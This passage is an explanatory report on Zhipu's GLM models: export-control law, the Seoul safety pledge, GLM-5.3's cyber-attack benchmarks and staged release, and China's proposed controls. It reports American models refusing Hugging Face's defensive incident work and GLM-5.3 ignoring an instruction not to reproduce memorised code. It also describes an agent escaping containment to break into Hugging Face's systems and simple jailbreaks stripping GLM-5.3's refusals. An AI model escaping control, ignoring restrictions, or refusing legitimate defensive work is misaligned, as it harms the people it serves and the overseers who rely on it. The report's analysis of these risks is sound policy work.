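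Zhipu adapted GLM-5 to run on Huawei chips, but there is no good evidence that it trained the model on them. Even so, if Chinese chips can serve Zhipu's customers, the company can keep more of its scarce Nvidia capacity for training, and its Chinese customers can run the model even if they lose access to American hardware. SemiAnalysis reports that Zhipu supports the same seven platforms for the later GLM-5.1.

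### What the rule means for people who download GLM

An American does not break the Entity List rule by downloading GLM weights. The rule is an export control that restricts what people send to Zhipu, not a general ban on dealing with the company.

Section 734.7 of the *Export Administration Regulations* also exempts published technology and software, meaning anything available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. This covers the weights that Zhipu posts openly under the MIT licence. An American company therefore doesn't need an export licence, despite Zhipu's listing, to run GLM-5 on its own servers, modify it or share the published version with a colleague abroad. Other laws, such as government procurement rules, might still limit where the company can use the model.

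Using Zhipu's paid API is legally riskier than running the weights locally. A programmer who uses the API as a coding assistant sends source code to Zhipu. If the code is unpublished and of American origin, this could count as exporting software to a listed company, even if the code would need no licence for other recipients in China. A user who runs the weights locally sends Zhipu nothing. US law is therefore, oddly, more lenient toward the form of access that Zhipu controls least.

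### The effect on joint safety work

MLex expected the listing to affect international cooperation, and safety research looks likely to suffer. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the summit, so other Chinese companies could reasonably conclude that signing such commitments earns them no goodwill from the US government.

The law still leaves a lot of room for cooperation. Published material is exempt, so American researchers can publish safety methods that Zhipu then uses, and they can write openly published papers with its staff. They can also test GLM's weights and publish the results. Zhipu can send them its own test results, because the rule does not restrict what the company sends out.

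Tests for dangerous biological or cyber abilities often rely on secret questions, because publishing them could spread hazardous knowledge or let developers train their models to pass. If an American laboratory gave Zhipu such a test, or unreleased monitoring software, the exemption for published material would not apply and the laboratory would probably need a licence. Such tests and software are among the most useful things one developer could share with another to help address severe risks. Even where a licence isn't necessary, an American university or company may decide that the legal advice costs more than the project is worth.

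There is no documented case of a safety project failing because of the listing. Zhipu remained in contact with foreign safety groups: it answered the Future of Life Institute's surveys in 2025 and 2026, and Zhang Peng signed the superintelligence statement nine months after the blacklisting. The listing also does not excuse Zhipu's lack of a published safety framework, since the company could have put one on its website without importing anything. The most plausible harm is to private technical exchange, where outsiders would not normally hear that lawyers had advised against a conversation.

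### The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department also used export controls against a leading American developer, forcing Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Four days later, Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model, for anyone to download. Anthropic's models remained unavailable for another two weeks, until 1 July. Nothing suggests that either the withdrawal or the release caused the other.

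Hsiao (2026), in *US AI restrictions face scrutiny as Chinese models gain ground*, contrasted Washington's tighter oversight with Zhipu's progress in models for cybersecurity, where the company was narrowing the gap with American developers. The timing helped critics of American restrictions, who argue that the government can stop only the companies within its reach, so users who lose an American model may switch to a Chinese one that it does not control. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the wider arrangement as licensing in practice, although the executive order behind it disclaims any licensing requirement.

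Supporters of oversight can draw the opposite lesson from the same events. After the government intervened, Anthropic took its models down and restored them 19 days later, which it could do because it had kept the weights. Once people had downloaded GLM-5.2, neither officials nor Zhipu could withdraw it. The critics' point also depends on GLM-5.2 being a good substitute for what Anthropic withdrew, and Zhipu is narrowing the gap but has not closed it. As the gap shrinks, the argument for restricting only American models gets weaker, but being unable to withdraw a Chinese model becomes a more serious problem.

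## Can the strongest GLM models be released openly under the Seoul pledge?

The Seoul commitments do not forbid open weights, but they require a company to hold a model back if safeguards cannot keep its severe risks below a threshold the company has set. Whether Zhipu may publish a particular GLM model therefore depends on what the model can do, which safeguards still work on a downloaded copy, and the threshold Zhipu sets. The evidence is best for cyberattacks, partly because government institutes in three countries and several companies have tested recent GLM models for this risk.

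### Release now, later or never

When Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it argued that advanced cyber-defence tools should reach open-source developers and small security teams instead of staying with a few closed-model companies, the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen wrote. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, likewise wants every defender to have more capable models, especially open ones, without unnecessary restrictions. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists other benefits of open models. People who run a model on their own machines keep their data private, can adapt the model to their needs and know that its developer can't change or withdraw it.

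AISI accepts those benefits but warns that publishing a highly cyber-capable model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Anyone can strip the safeguards from a copy, pass it on and run it unmonitored. Three days after the launch of GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with near-leading cyber skills would probably make threats grow faster, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that the model's weak safeguards had significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but added that defenders could benefit too. Both companies sell access to closed models and compete with Zhipu, which is a reason to check their warnings against AISI's work.

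Staged release is a compromise between these views. The developer first offers a model through a service it controls, uses the time to test the model and let defenders fix flaws, and then publishes the weights. Zhipu did this with GLM-5.3. Gabriel Wagner, who researches AI governance at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, compared the plan to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives vetted organisations access to its Mythos models, but said Zhipu's plan treats openness as an asset. Unlike Zhipu, Anthropic keeps its weights private permanently.

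### Hugging Face's emergency

In July 2026 an autonomous agent built with OpenAI's technology escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Several American models refused to help the company analyse the incident because they could not distinguish defensive work from malicious hacking, so Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, which Zhipu had released openly in June, according to Dunya News' *Chinese AI model gains attention after US safeguards limit cyber defence work* (2026).

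The American models were able to help but refused because of their safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed cybersecurity questions to an older model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had protections meant to block hacking-related tasks. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which may well solve the problem for that company. The programme is less useful to a small security team unknown to OpenAI, and a team responding to a break-in can't wait for someone to review its application.

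This is good evidence that defenders need access to a model that will help them, but weaker evidence that they need the strongest weights on launch day. GLM-5.2 was useful even though it was some months behind the best closed models. A hosted model with looser rules might have done the same job, although a company that runs the weights itself can keep the details of a break-in on its own machines. Hugging Face also has an interest in open releases because it hosts open models.

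Tests by security companies support the same conclusion. Semgrep scored models on finding a common kind of access-control flaw, penalising both missed flaws and false alarms. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, compared with 37% and 28% for two set-ups of Anthropic's coding agent, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. Semgrep's own purpose-built system scored between 53% and 61%. Better tools around an existing model can therefore help both defenders and attackers a lot.

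### How capable the models are

AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short cyber tasks and on simulated company networks that it had to attack without human help. It matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, and a closed model from almost seven months earlier on the networks. For most of 2025, leading open models had been six to ten months behind the best closed ones. A full-length run on a network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the comparable Claude models. The networks had no active defenders, so these results don't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-guarded company.

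The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, reached a similar estimate. The department had blacklisted Zhipu, but CAISI's findings were mixed. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's cyber ability as close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when the testers used publicly known tricks to get round refusals. It refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing attacks without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones.

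GLM-5.3 was a large step up, particularly in turning flaws into working attacks. ExploitBench measures this skill on 41 known flaws in browser software. The scores below come from CAISI and from Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, as well as press reports of Zhipu's results:

| Model | ExploitBench score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | Zhipu |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | Zhipu |
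| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | Zhipu |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5% | Zhipu |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 78.0% | Zhipu |

CAISI and Zhipu ran the test differently, so small gaps between their figures mean little. But their figures for GLM-5.2 roughly agree, which makes Zhipu's score for GLM-5.3 more believable. Anthropic's tests also support that score. GLM-5.3 completed an attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders in April because it feared misuse, but by the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3, which nearly matched it on ExploitBench.

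Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 trails the leading closed models vary. In September, CAISI put the gap at about four months and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model it had evaluated. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its longer estimate on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The AI security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios, each with several dependent stages, and the model completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment that was not identical, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

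Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October. It found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

In July the American and British institutes found that Kimi K3, an open model, did not achieve ExploitBench's most severe outcome on any of the 41 tasks, whereas the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so about 20 times on average. This gave some reason to think the alarm about open models was excessive, but Anthropic's results for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 make it hard to be similarly reassured about that model.

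Scores for finding flaws need more caution. In a separate test that used open-source code, Irregular found that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs it examined (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Memorisation could also inflate the model's 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws on which Zhipu ranked it first.

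Memory is a less likely explanation for what Epoch AI found in October. Users often receive a security update only after a delay, when the software maker has already published the fix. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could use this delay to attack six recent versions of the Firefox browser, with about $1,000 of computing.

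### Two weeks in August

Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights about two weeks later. The model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training. In the model card, the team writes that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". Some improvement was expected, though perhaps not at that speed, because Zhipu had deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

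Zhipu said it needed the two weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. Wagner told Reuters this was the first time, to Wagner's knowledge, that a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights, and took it as a sign that Chinese companies were getting better at managing the risks of open models. The public had waited only three days for GLM-5.2, while paying subscribers used it.

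Before GLM-5.3 launched, researchers from two Chinese universities and several security companies used it to find 2,436 verified flaws in 269 real software projects, more than 1,000 of them of medium or high risk, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Zhipu also opened OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws, which *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) says could help companies secure their systems. This work is useful for defence, but it doesn't test whether GLM-5.3's own safeguards work.

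It is less clear what Zhipu did during the delay. The model card contains no results from the security assessments and no list of changes to the safeguards. Axios reported that only selected security partners had access to the model, while DeepLearning.AI listed it as available through subscriptions and a paid API before the weights were released. Zhipu may have widened access within days. Meanwhile, it published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence.

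Zhipu described several layers of protection for GLM-5.3. They work quite differently once somebody has downloaded the model:

| Protection | On Zhipu's service | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Screening risky requests | Zhipu can apply it to every user | Absent unless the person running the copy adds it |
| Monitoring the model's work | Zhipu can step in | Zhipu sees nothing |
| Sensitive cyber functions for verified users only | Zhipu can check who is asking | Zhipu can't enforce it |
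| Training the model to refuse malicious tasks | Works alongside the other layers | Comes with the weights, but users can often remove it easily |

Training is therefore the only safeguard that stays with the released weights, and in GLM-5.3 it was weak. Irregular tested the officially released version, and it refused none of the attack tasks. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. If Zhipu spent the two weeks strengthening the refusals, it had little effect on the public version.

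Two weeks is also a short time for defenders. They have to find flaws, write fixes and get the updates to users, and the Firefox experiment shows that the last step alone can leave people exposed. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in the months before GLM-5.3 came out. But with a longer delay, teams like the one at Hugging Face would have to wait, and a rival might publish an equally capable model first. GLM-5.3 was well ahead of Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, however, so Zhipu probably had some time to spare.

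Zhipu could not undo the release of GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. People have downloaded the model from Hugging Face about 410,000 times in a single month, and others have posted 37 compressed versions. CAISI, Anthropic, Irregular and Epoch AI published their findings after the release. Zhipu can use those findings to improve its next model, but it can't correct the copies people already have.

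### Applying the Seoul promises to GLM-5.3

Under the Seoul text, Zhipu should first have stated a threshold for severe cyber risk, but there is no sign that it did. Zhipu has no known public safety framework, and the model card does not give a level of cyber ability at which the company would have kept the weights private. The delay suggests that somebody at Zhipu thought GLM-5.3 was close to a threshold, but outsiders don't know what it was. Aohan Zeng, the first named author of the GLM-5 technical report that the model card asks users to cite, has made no known comment on the decision.

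Zhipu had published no cyber scores for GLM-5.2, as CAISI pointed out, but it reported results on three cyber tests for GLM-5.3. These scores are only part of a risk assessment, which would also have to consider who could get the model, how easily they could remove its safeguards and how well prepared their targets were. There was also no threshold to compare the scores with.

The promise about safeguards is the hardest to keep with open weights. An attacker will use a copy with no screening or monitoring, probably after removing the trained refusals, so the risk from that version has to stay below the threshold. Safeguards on Zhipu's servers can't reduce that risk. Zhipu can publish a model whose abilities are tolerable without safeguards, or train the model so that it lacks the dangerous ones. A staged release also lowers the risk if defenders use the time to fix enough flaws.

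Zhipu could argue that GLM-5.3 passes. The model completed only three of Irregular's 13 scenarios, and a company might decide that a model's risk becomes intolerable only when it can reliably break into well-defended infrastructure. Many security experts would probably find that threshold too lax, but the pledge lets each company choose its own as long as it explains the choice, which Zhipu hasn't done.

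Zhipu published benchmark scores, but the model card does not say how much risk remains after safeguards. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Zhipu kept its promise to withhold models with intolerable risks. The pledge may well have allowed Zhipu to release GLM-5.3, but it also required an explanation that Zhipu did not give.

### Studying how the model behaves

Besides misuse by people, another concern is whether GLM-5.3 follows instructions. Irregular explicitly told it not to output code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way. Irregular advised organisations to check how reliably the model follows restrictions before giving it more freedom.

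Open weights make safety research easier, because outsiders can run the model as often as they like and read the reasoning it writes out. The GLM-130B paper gave this as one of its arguments for openness in 2022, and the argument has held up fairly well. AISI, for example, does some safety research that requires access to weights. But a developer can also make this research possible before a public release by giving selected outsiders the weights early.

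### China's proposed export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry and its science and technology ministry opened a consultation on adding 40 technologies, 23 of them involving AI, to the country's export-control catalogue. The proposal would prohibit the export of AI technology for generating or altering malicious code and restrict technology for finding software flaws, because the commerce ministry thinks others could use it to attack critical infrastructure. Comments were due by 15 November. The notice also requires companies to register specified exports in advance until the revised catalogue takes effect.

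The proposal doesn't name GLM-5.3 and would probably not affect the existing weights. The commerce ministry explains that the proposal would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, much as American export law exempts published software.

It is less certain how the controls would apply to the next GLM model. If the ministries treat the first publication of weights as an export, Zhipu might need approval before releasing a model that is good at finding flaws, and could not release it at all if officials decided that the ban on malicious code covered it. The state could then impose the kind of delay that Zhipu chose for itself in August. If publication does not count as an export, Zhipu could avoid the controls by publishing a model online, even though they are meant to keep attack tools out of foreign hands. It is also unclear how the categories would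 apply to a general coding model that is good at hacking.

The proposal would cover restricted technology that a company sends abroad for a customer to run locally, so it could affect Zhipu's growing business of installing models for clients in Southeast Asia. Remote use through an API would not count as an export. For Zhipu's foreign customers, this is close to the reverse of the American rules, which are more lenient toward downloads than API use.
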